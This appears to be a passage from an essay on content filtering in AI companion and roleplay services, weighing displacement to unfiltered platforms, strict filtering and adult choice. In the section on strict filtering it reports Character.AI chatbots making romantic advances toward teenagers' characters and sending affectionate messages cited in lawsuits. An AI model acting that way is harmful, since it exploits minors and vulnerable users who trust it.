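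*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts by people describing their own romantic relationships with AI. Between 2017 and 2025, the discussion shifted from happy relationships towards platforms' rules, technical problems and effects on real life. This shows that users were thinking more about the companies in control, but it doesn't show that they were leaving those companies' platforms.

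The best evidence that users switched platforms is NovelAI's early growth after AI Dungeon introduced its filter, though nobody recorded how many of the new users came from AI Dungeon. Most of those who did were presumably looking for ordinary fiction without interruptions, so their move doesn't show what happened to the prohibited stories.

A stricter filter could increase the total number of prohibited scenes if even a small share of users move to an unfiltered service. In an invented example, 1,000 people each get one prohibited scene a week past a weak filter. A stricter filter cuts this to one scene every five weeks, but 10% of the people move to an unfiltered service and get ten scenes a week there. The 900 who stay get 180 scenes a week between them and the 100 who left get 1,000, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,180. If only 5% had moved, it would have fallen to 690. With these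 numbers, the filter stops reducing the total once about 8% of the people leave.

The stricter filter would still protect everyone on the first service who never wanted such scenes. That is a good reason to filter even if many other users move elsewhere.

To measure displacement, researchers would need traffic or survey data that follow the same people from one service to another. Such data matter most for the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI. If many of them now use sites that ask only for a birthdate, the ban may have protected them less than their parents believe. No published data seem to show where they went.

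### The case for strict filtering

A company can't tell which of its users is a 14-year-old with a false birthdate or an adult in crisis, and its model may turn a scene sexual when nobody asked for it. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said it was difficult to make such a service "really safe for everyone" and unfiltered at the same time, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. The risks of an unfiltered service include a user's death, which can't be undone, whereas a novelist who loses a scene to a filter can still write it by hand.

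The best reply is that strict filtering hasn't provided this safety. Character.AI filtered every user's chats, but its chatbots still made advances to characters played by teenagers. Some of the most alarming messages in the lawsuits were affectionate ones that no filter for sex or violence would catch. Replika's restriction on sexual content distressed users, and the company partly reversed it within two months. Users said the company had encouraged their attachment by promising sexual content in its advertisements before removing it. The danger to children is a strong reason to give them a different service, but a much weaker reason to put the same restrictions on adults.

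### The case for adult choice

Adults can already buy novels about murder, torture and sex, and nobody has shown that writing such scenes with an AI is worse for them than reading them. Adult users' needs also differ too much for one filter setting to suit everyone. On the same forums, some people wanted more romance and others wanted their characters to stop flirting. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or labelling characters with tags and warnings as Archive of Our Own does. Gao and colleagues propose filters that users can adjust for each task, perhaps only for people with no record of misuse. Either approach would suit a survivor of abuse who wants to write about it on some days and avoid the subject on others.

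Critics can fairly reply that a novel doesn't adapt to its reader, and that choice means little for a child who has passed as an adult or for someone who can't stop after 19 hours. The child's case calls for better age checks, though these are imperfect. Compulsive use has little to do with whether a scene is violent or sexual. Character.AI sent emails inviting people to try new characters, and a platform worried about compulsive use could stop sending such emails before removing violence from users' stories.
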